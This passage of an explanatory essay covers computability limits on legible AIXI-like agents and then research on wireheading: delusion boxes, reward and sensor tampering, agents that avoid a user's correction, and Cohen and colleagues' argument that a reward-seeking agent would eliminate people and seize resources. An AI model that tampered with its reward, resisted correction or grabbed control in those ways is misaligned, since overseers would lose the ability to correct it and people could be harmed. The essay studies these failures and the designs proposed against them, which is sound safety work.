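A strong enough statistical pattern in $p$ would break this inequality. Suppose that $p$ has 10,000 bits and that 6,000 of them are ones. About $2^{9{,}703}$ strings of that length have that many ones, so one could specify $p$ by giving its position in a list of them, which takes about 9,700 bits, and the number of ones, which takes a few more. This saves over 250 bits. If the instructions for unpacking the description take fewer bits than it saves, $p$ wasn't the shortest program. The same reasoning excludes repeated blocks and anything else that a short routine could exploit. Programs written by people are full of such patterns, including repeated names, stock phrases and comments, so file compressors can shrink them a great deal. Wyeth calls what is left after perfect compression "executable noise".

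An inspector couldn't even confirm that a large program was the shortest one with its output. Gregory Chaitin, in *Elegant Lisp Programs*, calls a program elegant if no smaller program has the same output, and shows that beyond a certain size nobody can prove that any particular program is elegant. Otherwise one could write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds a proof that some program larger than itself is elegant, and then runs that program. The searching program would have the same output as the elegant program while being smaller, which contradicts the definition of elegant.

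The noise may not matter much to someone trying to find the diamonds in a model, because a program's text is different from the states it passes through when it runs. A compressed novel looks like noise until someone decompresses it. A program of 1,000 bits may fill a million bits of work tape, and anyone who has the program, its inputs and the number of steps so far can recompute everything on that tape. If the inputs are short, the tape is therefore highly compressible, unlike noise. It could contain a grid of squares with a marker for the robot, or something like the digits of π, which have a short description but no pattern that a reader would notice. So the proof leaves open whether an inspector could read the states, which is where they would look for the diamonds.

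Even very simple programs can be incompressible. The shortest program that prints ones forever is incompressible up to the constant, yet anyone who knows the machine's instructions can read it. The online notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* argues that Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness better than complexity, because it is highest for completely random things. A shortest program has steps that fit together, unlike a random string, but both can pass the same statistical tests because the tests don't measure what the bits do when a machine runs them.

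The proof weakens once there is a time limit. It relies on a program that first prints $p$ and then runs it, and doing both may take more than $t$ steps. The shortest program within the time limit can therefore contain patterns that only a slow program could exploit. Suppose good predictions require knowing which numbers below 10,000 are prime. The shortest program overall would probably work out the primes when it needed them. If that took too long, the shortest fast program might instead store a list of all 1,229 primes, which an inspector could well recognise.

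AIXItl, as Hutter defined it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, doesn't favor shorter programs among those within its length limit. The policy program it follows may include instructions that never run, or the same routine written out fifty times. The way AIXItl selects programs gives no reason to expect either noise or clear code.

### General predictors must be long

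The programs discussed so far have been hypotheses or policies inside an agent. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers how simple the whole predictor can be. A predictor here is a program that takes the bits of a sequence so far and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It may use any amount of computation and data.

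Let $\mathcal{C}_n$ be the set of infinite sequences that some program of at most $n$ bits generates, and let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence in $\mathcal{C}_n$. Legg's theorem is that, for some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $n$,

$$p\in P_n \;\Rightarrow\; K(p) > n-c$$

The proof constructs a sequence that contradicts the predictor at every step. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on makes it wrong every time. For any predictor $p$, one can run $p$ and write down the opposite of each guess to get a sequence that $p$ never learns. A program for this sequence needs only $p$ and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$. If $p$ learns everything in $\mathcal{C}_n$, this sequence can't be in $\mathcal{C}_n$,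 so its complexity is more than $n$, and the complexity of $p$ must therefore be more than about $n$. The argument also works for predictors that give probabilities, because one can write down the bit with the lower predicted probability at each step.

Legg also shows that a predictor need not be much longer than this. Let $h$ be the number of programs up to $n$ bits long that generate an infinite sequence. To predict the next bit after $k$ bits, the predictor runs all programs up to $n$ bits long in parallel until $h$ of them have each produced $k+1$ bits. It then predicts bit $k+1$ of the first of these on the list that matches the data. Apart from a fixed piece of code, the predictor contains only the number $h$, which takes up about 1,020 bits for $n = 1{,}000$.

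A second theorem in the same paper states that for any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "$p$ is in $P_n$", there is a number $m$ such that for every $n$ above $m$ the system cannot prove any true statement of this form. To see why, imagine a program that searches for the first such proof for a given $n$ and prints the predictor it is about. The program consists of fixed code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write, so the predictor would have a complexity of that order. But by Legg's first theorem its complexity must be about $n$, which is a contradiction when $n$ is large. Legg estimates that $m$ is around 1,000 for reasonable systems, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Both results extend to reinforcement learners, since an agent has to predict its rewards.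 *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) restates the conclusion that no learning algorithm is both implementable and able to learn all computable data.

AIXItl's time limit explains how this apparent counterexample can be extremely general even though its source code is tiny. Legg describes a predictor of fixed, small size that, after $n$ bits, runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches the bits so far. It eventually learns every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, however complex the sequence. Replacing $2^n$ with $2^{2^n}$ gives a predictor that learns still more and is hardly any longer. Long predictors are therefore necessary only for sequences that take an extraordinary amount of computation to generate.

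If a short program with a time limit is to cover everything in $\mathcal{C}_n$, even for only the first million bits, the limit must allow for the slowest program of up to $n$ bits that outputs that many. That program's running time grows faster than any computable function of $n$. The limit must also have high Kolmogorov complexity. Given any $t$ that exceeds the running time of every halting program of up to $n$ bits, a short program could run all programs of up to $n$ bits for $t$ steps, list their outputs, and print the first string not on the list. That string has a complexity of more than $n$, so about $n$ bits of information must have come from $t$.

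The length that Legg's theorem requires is therefore in the time limit. A designer can keep the source code short by writing $t$ as, say, a tower of a hundred exponents, an enormous number with a short description. But then the agent's whole predictor also has a short description, and the sequence that contradicts every one of its guesses is only slightly more complex than the predictor. Generating each bit of that sequence requires running the whole predictor, which takes longer than the limit allows any single program inside it.

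A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests another way to store the number, using the first digits of Chaitin's constant, which is the probability that a random program halts. One runs more and more programs for longer and longer until the total weight of those that have halted reaches the stored value, and uses the time this took as the limit. Each extra digit halves, on average, the weight of the halting programs that are too slow to be included. (A reply points out that this applies to Solomonoff induction, and that AIXItl works by searching for proofs.)

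A complex predictor can still be legible. Legg's own construction consists of a page of clear instructions and one number $h$, and we know exactly what $h$ means, even though its digits look random and no algorithm can compute it for every $n$. A list of a million labelled coin flips is also complex and easy to understand. Complexity in this sense measures the minimum amount of text an inspector would have to read, not how hard that text is to interpret.

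I also doubt that the theorem has much bearing on physical environments.

A real environment has to produce its percepts in real time, so it is hard to see how it could generate the sequences that make long predictors necessary. Legg considers limiting the theory to sequences that are quick to compute, but finds that this makes the problem trivial because a small fixed predictor learns them all. A more realistic theory would also have to limit the predictor's computation and account for how fast it learns, which Legg expects to be much harder to analyse.

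### For some problems, no program is fastest

Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 is about running time instead of length. Choose any computable function $R$ that grows, such as $R(x)=2^x$. There is then a computable function $f$ such that for every program $i$ that computes $f$, another program $j$ also computes it and satisfies

$$R\big(T_j(x)\big)\le T_i(x)\quad\text{for all but finitely many inputs } x$$

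where $T_i(x)$ is the number of steps that program $i$ takes on input $x$. With $R(x)=2^x$, wherever the slower program takes $2^{1000}$ steps, the faster one takes at most 1,000, apart from a finite number of exceptions. The theorem applies to the faster program too, so the improvements never end.

*Ten Years of Speedup* (Van Emde Boas, 1975) gives a compact proof. It defines the function $f$ by a procedure that works through a list of all programs. On input $x$, the procedure gives each program near the start of the list a time budget, and earlier programs get far larger budgets. It crosses off any program that finishes within its budget and chooses a value for $f(x)$ that differs from that program's output. A crossed-off program therefore can't compute $f$, so every program that does compute $f$ must keep exceeding its budget.

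The procedure spends most of its computing time on the programs at the top of the list. But it crosses off each program at most once, so from some input onwards, say, the top ten programs no longer affect the value of $f$. A faster program can store the earlier values in a table and skip the top ten from then on, and a still faster one can skip the top hundred in the same way.

The hard part is knowing how long the table has to be. The procedure will never cross off some of the top ten, and there is no general way to tell which. Van Emde Boas notes that one could instead store how many of the ten it will eventually cross off. That is a whole number from 0 to 10, so one of eleven programs is right, but we may have no way to find out which. Blum proved that when $R$ grows fast enough, no algorithm can turn every program for $f$ into a faster one. A commenter on Wyeth's essay describes the speedup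 as replacing a long computation with a table "full of uncomputable data", and explains that the faster programs may rely on some machine never halting, even though the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove this.

The argument for opacity is that an agent under strong pressure to be fast may come to contain facts of this kind, such as a number or a table that makes a program quicker but that might have no proof of correctness. An inspector may still understand what such a fact means without a proof. In van Emde Boas's example, the inspector could understand that the stored number counts the programs that the procedure will cross off, but could not check that the number is correct.

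There are also reasons to doubt that such speedups matter in practice. Blum's theorem guarantees only that some functions behave like this, and the known examples are artificial. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that any of them would also encode an interesting mathematical theory. The speedup can also fail on finitely many inputs, and a program that is faster only on inputs beyond $10^{1000}$ is useless in practice. Storing a full table avoids most of the slow cases, but then nobody can predict the program's size. The program stays small if it stores only the count, but it is then slow on an initial stretch of inputs of unknown length.

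Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs that nobody can prove correct. Given a formal specification of a problem, Hutter's algorithm spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that some program solves it within some time bound, 10% computing those bounds, and 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far. For any program $p$ with a provable time bound $t_p$, the total time on input $x$ is at most

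$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound itself, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on $x$. The constants are enormous. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, $c_p$ is more than $10^{300}$.

Hutter also proves that one program is both the fastest, in this sense, and at most a constant longer than the shortest program that provably solves the problem. So among programs with proofs, speed on large inputs doesn't require ever longer programs. AIXItl also requires proofs, but only that a policy program's self-ratings are valid. Such a program could choose actions using an unexplained table, as long as the proof didn't depend on the table being right.

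### Short code that learns

Wyeth uses these results to question the hope that a beautiful, well-commented algorithm for intelligence would be safe because people could understand it. Wyeth conjectures that intelligent algorithms become very complicated as they approach the limit of what is possible, even if they start from a simple core. A fairly short program could learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". Wyeth admits that the more rigorous reasons for this conjecture tend to apply less widely.

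The most widely applicable reason comes from experience with deep learning. The algorithms for training and running a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, are fairly simple, but the trained network is very hard to understand. Wyeth connects this with Legg's theorem by pointing out that people usually compare Solomonoff induction to the trained network's ability to pick up patterns from its input. The predictor is then the complex network rather than the short training code.

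That fits the theorem but isn't a consequence of it. Legg's lower bound applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, and no language model does that. A trained network's complexity can't be much more than that of its training code, data and random choices combined, so most of it presumably comes from the data. One commenter illustrates this with the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write such facts into the source code, the code becomes enormous, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code has to define a learner that discovers them, and someone who can read the learner can't necessarily read what it has learned. This explanation doesn't depend on a theorem about computability, and it applies to the bounded agents as much as to neural networks.

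Wyeth also doubts that legible source code would make an agent safe. Wyeth thinks safety depends on what the algorithm optimises, so a complicated algorithm might be about as safe as a simple one with the same target. A short algorithm might also develop internal goals that differ from its official target. A commenter replies that understanding an implementation can at least rule out particular failures. The commenter's example is an agent with tightly bounded probabilities, which nobody could manipulate with tiny chances of enormous rewards.

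### How much each argument proves

A program's correct predictions don't determine what the bits on its work tape stand for, with or without time limits. An inspector therefore needs other evidence, such as the program's structure or a restriction on how it may store things. This point about predictions is the simplest part of the argument from Rice's theorem, and it proves the most about reading these agents. The theorem itself adds little for the bounded agents, which can in principle be tested exhaustively.

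Next, the incompressibility result shows that the text of AIXI's heaviest program has almost no redundancy, but it weakens under a time limit and doesn't apply to AIXItl's choice of policies. Legg's theorem covers every computable agent, but it only establishes a minimum length for extremely general agents, and a long program can be clear. Blum's theorem proves the least, because it guarantees unexplained shortcuts only for specially constructed problems. None of the four results shows that a program that predicts a room with diamonds in it must be unreadable.

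## Goals defined on what the agent observes

The easiest new goal to give an AIXI-like agent is one that depends only on the history, because the designer doesn't have to read any of the programs inside it. A utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every complete history, takes the place of the sum of rewards in the action formula:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\,u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

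Percepts no longer need to include a reward, so the formula contains only observations $o$. For an agent with a camera, $u$ might be the number of frames in which an image-recognition program finds a diamond. AIXI is the special case in which each observation includes a reward and $u$ adds up the rewards.

### Fixed and uncertain utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called agents of this kind observation-utility maximisers. They differ from reward maximisers in how they assess plans to tamper with their own goal. Suppose an agent could rewire itself so that its score always reads as the maximum. A reward maximiser would rate this plan highly because it predicts a high number on the reward wire. An observation-utility maximiser assesses the plan with its current utility function, and would rate it poorly because it would stop collecting pictures of diamonds after the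 rewiring. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, remark that a reward maximiser keeps working against every attempt to stop it from seizing its reward signal, and that observation-utility agents don't have this problem.

The designer still has to write down $u$. Dewey's second kind of agent, the value learner, starts out unsure which utility function is right and treats its history as evidence. The designer supplies a rule $P(u\,|\,h)$ that gives the probability of each candidate function after a history $h$. In the action formula, the term $u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)$ becomes

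$$\sum_u P(u\,|\,h_m)\,u(h_m)$$

where $h_m$ is the whole imagined history up to the planning limit. The agent thus judges each possible future by the probabilities it would hold at the end of that future.

The article *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone gives a 70% probability to the utility function that counts only deliveries to the workplace. If it flies straight to the workplace, its expected utility is 0.7. If it phones first, it will know which function is right before it sets off, so its expected utility is 1 minus the utility lost to the delay. A value learner therefore asks about its goal for the same reason that AIXI explores, when the information is expected to add more utility than is lost in getting it.

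The sum over utility functions is a function of the history, so a value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with a more complicated $u$. The designer must now specify what counts as evidence about the utility function. If the rule treats a text message as proof that the customer is at home, and home is nearer, the drone has a reason to send that message itself from the customer's phone. A better rule would ignore messages that the drone had sent, but the designer would have to foresee every such trick. Demski and Garrabrant give a more harmful example, in which the agent drugs people to make its job easier.

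### When programs stop predicting

Replacing the rewards also raises a mathematical problem. In 2012, Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* removed the planning limit and compared policies over infinite histories. But some environment programs output, say, a hundred percepts and then run forever without outputting another. Because of the halting problem, the universal mixture can't exclude all such programs, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1.

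Under AIXI's usual definition of value, an agent whose history ends keeps the rewards it has collected. But a general utility function defined only on infinite histories is undefined for a history that stops at step 100. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways of assigning value to histories that end.

The first reading treats the missing probability as the chance that the history really ends there, which earlier writers called the agent's death. The designer then has to assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this reading. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in 2016 that, under this reading, an agent whose rewards are all negative becomes suicidal, because death counts as a reward of zero.

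The second reading treats the missing probability as ignorance. Something will happen next, but some of the agent's hypotheses don't specify what. Suppose a predictor gives probability 1/4 to the next bit being 0 and 1/4 to its being 1. On the death reading, the missing 1/2 is the probability that no bit will come, whereas on the ignorance reading a bit will come, and the probability that it is a 1 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. The agent's belief is then the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the probability the mixture gives it.

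An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for utilities that are never negative is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

Here $\nu(u\ge b)$ is the agent's guaranteed probability of getting a utility of at least $b$. The integral adds these probabilities over all utility levels $b$. Missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation reaches that level.

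For example, suppose a bet on the uncertain bit pays 3 for a 1 and 1 for a 0. The agent is certain to get at least 1 and can be sure of only a 1/4 chance of the additional 2, so the bet is worth 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5. That is also its ordinary expected value if the bit is a 1 with probability 1/4, the least favourable distribution in the set. In general, for the mixtures considered here, the Choquet integral gives the expected utility in the worst case that the agent's beliefs allow.

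### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where the treatment of missing probability matters. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but each time the environment program has a one-half chance of stopping before it delivers the reward. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the reward at step $t$ only if the program has kept going $t$ times in a row, which has probability $2^{-t}$. Its value on the death reading is

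$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

so the safe policy is better.

On the ignorance reading, the risky policy is worth more than 2/3. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so even in the worst case each unpredicted step earns 1. The agent is guaranteed 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. The total is $1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$, so the risky policy is better. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst case would be 0 at every unpredicted step, and the value would return to 2/3.

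Another option is to ignore programs that have stopped predicting and rescale the rest, as Solomonoff suggested, but the risky policy then seems to carry no risk.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
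| Ignored, with the other predictions rescaled | 1 | 2 |

The death reading and the ignorance reading agree whenever rewards can be 0 but never negative, since Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals AIXI's usual value. So one can describe ordinary AIXI either as an agent that expects to die when its programs stop or as one that assumes the worst about whatever they fail to predict.

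They also show when a best policy exists. Suppose an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward is $1-1/t$ if it does so at step $t$. Waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. A best policy does exist if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility to within any chosen margin. Discounted rewards meet this condition, but the number of diamond pictures in an endless history doesn't unless later pictures are given less weight.

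The ignorance reading has an advantage in computability. If some procedure can approach $u$ from below, with estimates that only rise and that converge on the right value, then another can approach the agent's Choquet value in the same way. This need not be possible on the death reading. Each time a slow program turns out to predict another percept, some probability moves from "the history ended here" to "the history went on". If going on is worse than ending, as it is with negative rewards, the estimate has to fall. The Choquet integral has already assumed the worst continuation, so new predictions can only raise it. (The best action remains out of reach even so. When two estimates are both still rising, the lower one may yet overtake the other.)

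Neither reading has a compelling justification so far. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program tends to stop predicting where the agent would die. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they call their analysis exploratory.

### Pictures in front of the camera

With these tools, one can define an agent that pursues nearly any goal about its own history of actions and observations, but diamonds themselves are not part of that history. An agent whose utility is the number of camera frames that show a diamond can find real diamonds, but it is usually easier to put a photograph of one in front of its camera.

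Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) represents this possibility with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. Every observation passes through the box, and part of each action is a small program that sets how the box changes the observations. At first the box leaves them unchanged. The paper then considers four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions, once each has learned that it probably has such a box.

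The reward maximiser sets the box to report a reward of 1, the highest possible, at every step. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will start using the box once its credence that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. With $\bar r=0.5$, this threshold is two thirds.

The goal-seeker gets its utility once, when its observations satisfy a fixed test, and each step of delay halves the value. It can program the box to produce the shortest series of observations that passes. If that series takes three steps and reaching the goal without the box takes ten, the box is worth trying whenever the agent's credence that it will work is above $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. Similarly, a fixed utility function removes the camera agent's incentive to rewrite its goal, but gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

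An agent that gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation also uses the box to make its observations monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many environment programs as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns little from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would be useful for making discoveries, but not for a goal like producing diamonds.

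The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also stop seeing the world as it is, because their goals concern their observations and they have to replace those observations. The reward maximiser only has to replace its reward, so it can keep watching the world. This difference matters if something might damage the agent. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, the reward maximiser behaved, in a simplified case, exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeker would have to choose between watching for danger and using the box to get false observations. It might first hide, remove threats or negotiate, and then use the box once it was safe.

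These are informal arguments about ideal agents, but the behaviour has also been shown in a running program. In 2017 John Aslanides released AIXIjs, a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents. One of its small grid worlds was built with a tile where the agent can alter its own sensors, and the reward-maximising agent goes there.

### Why a capable agent would try it

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already discovered the box. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for such opportunities. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets up the argument with another imaginary box, whose screen always correctly shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number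 from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward.

As with the diamonds and the operator's button, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be the number on the screen or whatever number the camera records. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Suppose the screen shows 0.5, the agent gives the camera hypothesis only 10% credence, and it has 100 steps left. If the screen hypothesis is right, the agent wastes a step on the test and loses perhaps 0.1. If the camera hypothesis is right, it gains 0.5 at each remaining step, or about 50. The expected loss is 0.09 and the expected gain is about 5, so the agent runs the test. The test will also support the camera hypothesis, because the number the agent receives is physically the one the camera records.

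According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would reason as well as before, so it would plan to keep its reward safe, perhaps by eliminating anyone who might remove the card. It could always use more energy to make its sensors a little more secure, so it would end up competing with people for energy and other resources, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that it would win.

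This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to think of the camera hypothesis, and its prior must not favour the screen hypothesis so heavily that a test isn't worthwhile. The agent must also lose little by running the test and understand the value of running it. Finally, it must be able to take lasting control of its sensors and defeat the people who try to stop it. A designer might hope to break the assumption about the prior, but nothing in AIXI's preference for short programs favours the screen hypothesis.

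The argument is shorter when the goal is about observations. The camera agent's utility function depends only on pictures, so the agent is not uncertain about whether pictures or diamonds matter, and it doesn't need a test to find out that a photograph counts.

The interview also covers the objection that systems trained by reinforcement learning may not aim at reward. AIXI aims at reward by definition, as do the bounded agents that plan with its formula. For a trained network, the objection concerns what training produces, which the argument doesn't cover.

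### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), published two years before that argument, describes an agent that would not hold up the card. The agent takes its most credible hypotheses, enough to cover a set share of its total credence, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among them, instead of averaging over all its hypotheses. When prospects look poor, it can hand the decision to a mentor, who may be human.

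The agent expects 0.5 from honest work under both the screen and camera hypotheses. Under the screen hypothesis, it expects only 0.4 from the card, so the card's worst case is at most 0.4. The pessimistic agent therefore keeps doing honest work, however much it would gain from the card if the camera hypothesis were right. Since it never runs the test, the two hypotheses keep their relative weights.

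Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. They also prove that in the long run it does at least about as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often.

The agent has to consider both the screen hypothesis and the true environment. If it considers only enough hypotheses to cover 90% of its credence, and the camera hypothesis alone has 95%, the pessimistic agent ignores the screen hypothesis and holds up the card. The designer must also assume that reward followed true value in everything the mentor did. If the mentor ever covered the camera and received a high reward, that would refute the screen hypothesis and give the agent a precedent for tampering.

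### Treating reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the reward signal, but their agent tries to maximise an unknown true utility function of the state of the world instead. A judge who knows this function observes the state and emits a matching reward, which the agent's sensor may change before the agent receives it.

Treating reward as evidence about the utility function doesn't by itself stop an agent from tampering with its reward sensor. A chess-playing agent might give probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. The agent could lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible on the first function, so the agent would become certain of the second and value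 the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent chooses exactly as a reward maximiser does.

Their remedy compares two predictions. $B(r\,|\,s)$ is the probability that the sensor will report reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(r\,|\,s)$ is the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$, given the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state that could result:

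$$B(r\,|\,s)=C(r\,|\,s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

After a loss with the sensor fixed, $B$ gives a report of 1 probability 1, but $C$ gives it only 1/3, so the rule forbids that plan. Among the permitted actions, the value of an action $a$ simplifies to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\,|\,a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

where $C(u)$ is the agent's current credence in the utility function $u$. The reward no longer appears. Losing on purpose is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, which is worse than the neutral position.

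The agent still learns from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone looking for milk, who should change their belief about whether there is milk in the fridge when they see it, not when they decide to open the door. In a toy test with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum. The restricted agent based its beliefs about utility on two states known to be free of tampering, and under most settings the rule let it choose only states without tampering.

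The guarantee requires strong assumptions. When the sensor is intact, $B$ and $C$ must agree, so the designer has to find a prior over utility functions that matches the agent's predictions of reward. At least one action must pass the rule. Sensors must go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them, since otherwise the agent would learn from false rewards. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

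The agent must also not give too much weight to the candidate utility function "whatever the sensor reports". No reward could contradict this function, and an agent that gave it enough weight would have a direct reason to tamper with the sensor.

### Following the causal paths

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward, and even then it might not have one.

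They apply this first to the program that computes the reward. In their grid world, the agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake, but is corrected if the agent passes the user. Two other tiles let the agent flip the reward values of rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

An agent that judges future states by its current reward function has no reason to seek a more generous one, but it may want to keep the one it has. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it then collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that this second agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if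 the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world. Its behaviour then depends on whether the user's corrections match what the user values.

Two other designs let the agent plan ahead for corrections. In one, the agent learns the intended reward function directly from what users say and do. The designer has to specify how those data relate to the users' real preferences, because the agent never observes true reward and so can't learn the relation. In the other, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This requires a policy that doesn't manipulate the user, and an agent that can predict how the user would have responded to it. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

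The photograph problem concerns the program's input instead. In a second grid world, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view. Everitt and colleagues compare the fake to a little picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

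They prove that a reward function of the history can solve this if some fixed policy reliably performs the task. The history includes the agent's actions, so the reward can depend on whether the agent has followed that policy. In the grid world, the function would give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks to the right and then stops. So the history may contain enough information to distinguish real diamonds from taped ones, even when the pictures are identical.

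A designer who knew the right sequence of actions could program it directly and would not need a learning agent. When nobody has described the environment in advance, the same actions can lead to diamonds in one world and photographs in another. A utility function that distinguished diamonds from photographs would have to infer from the history what the world is like, which the environment programs already do. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider calculating the reward from the agent's own belief about the state of the world. This belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises, but it may already represent where the diamonds are. Hibbard favours the same approach in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* and acknowledges that it needs an accurate model. The designer would also have to know which part of that model represents the diamonds.

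## Goals defined on the world: the diamond example

An agent whose goal is about pictures of diamonds can achieve it with a photograph. To make an agent pursue the diamonds themselves, its designer has to write a utility function about things outside the agent. AIXI's formula represents those things only inside the environment programs, if at all. Yudkowsky (2015) posed this as a concrete problem on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI alignment. The task is to describe a program that, with unlimited computing power, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could.

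### Why diamond

Diamond can be defined in physical terms, which nobody knows how to do for complicated human values such as "a good life". Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. Graphite doesn't count as diamond, because each of its carbon atoms bonds to only three others. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to four others, as measured by a clock travelling with each atom. A gram of diamond contains about $5\times10^{22}$ atoms, so keeping it intact for a year adds about $5\times10^{22}$ atom-years.

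With a definition this precise, the agent has little room to satisfy the wording in a way nobody intended. If the problem is still unsolved, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is hard to give an agent a goal. A commenter on the article doubts that making diamonds is a much easier goal than what people really care about.

The full problem includes several other difficulties. A real computer is part of the world, so the agent could damage itself, and it might have to deal with other agents that can predict it. To avoid these difficulties, Yudkowsky also describes an "unreflective" diamond maximiser, which runs on a computer outside the physics of its world and meets no such agents. The remaining problem is mostly ontology identification, which means finding whatever in a learned model corresponds to the things a goal is about.

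Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides this into two unknowns. Designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon nuclei contain six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks could be made of something more basic. Or designers may know exactly what diamonds are, but not how the agent's model represents them.

The second unknown arises in AIXI because its environment programs share a format only for actions and percepts. A rule that correctly counts carbon atoms on one program's work tape may therefore count something unrelated on another's.

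### A lamp and three programs

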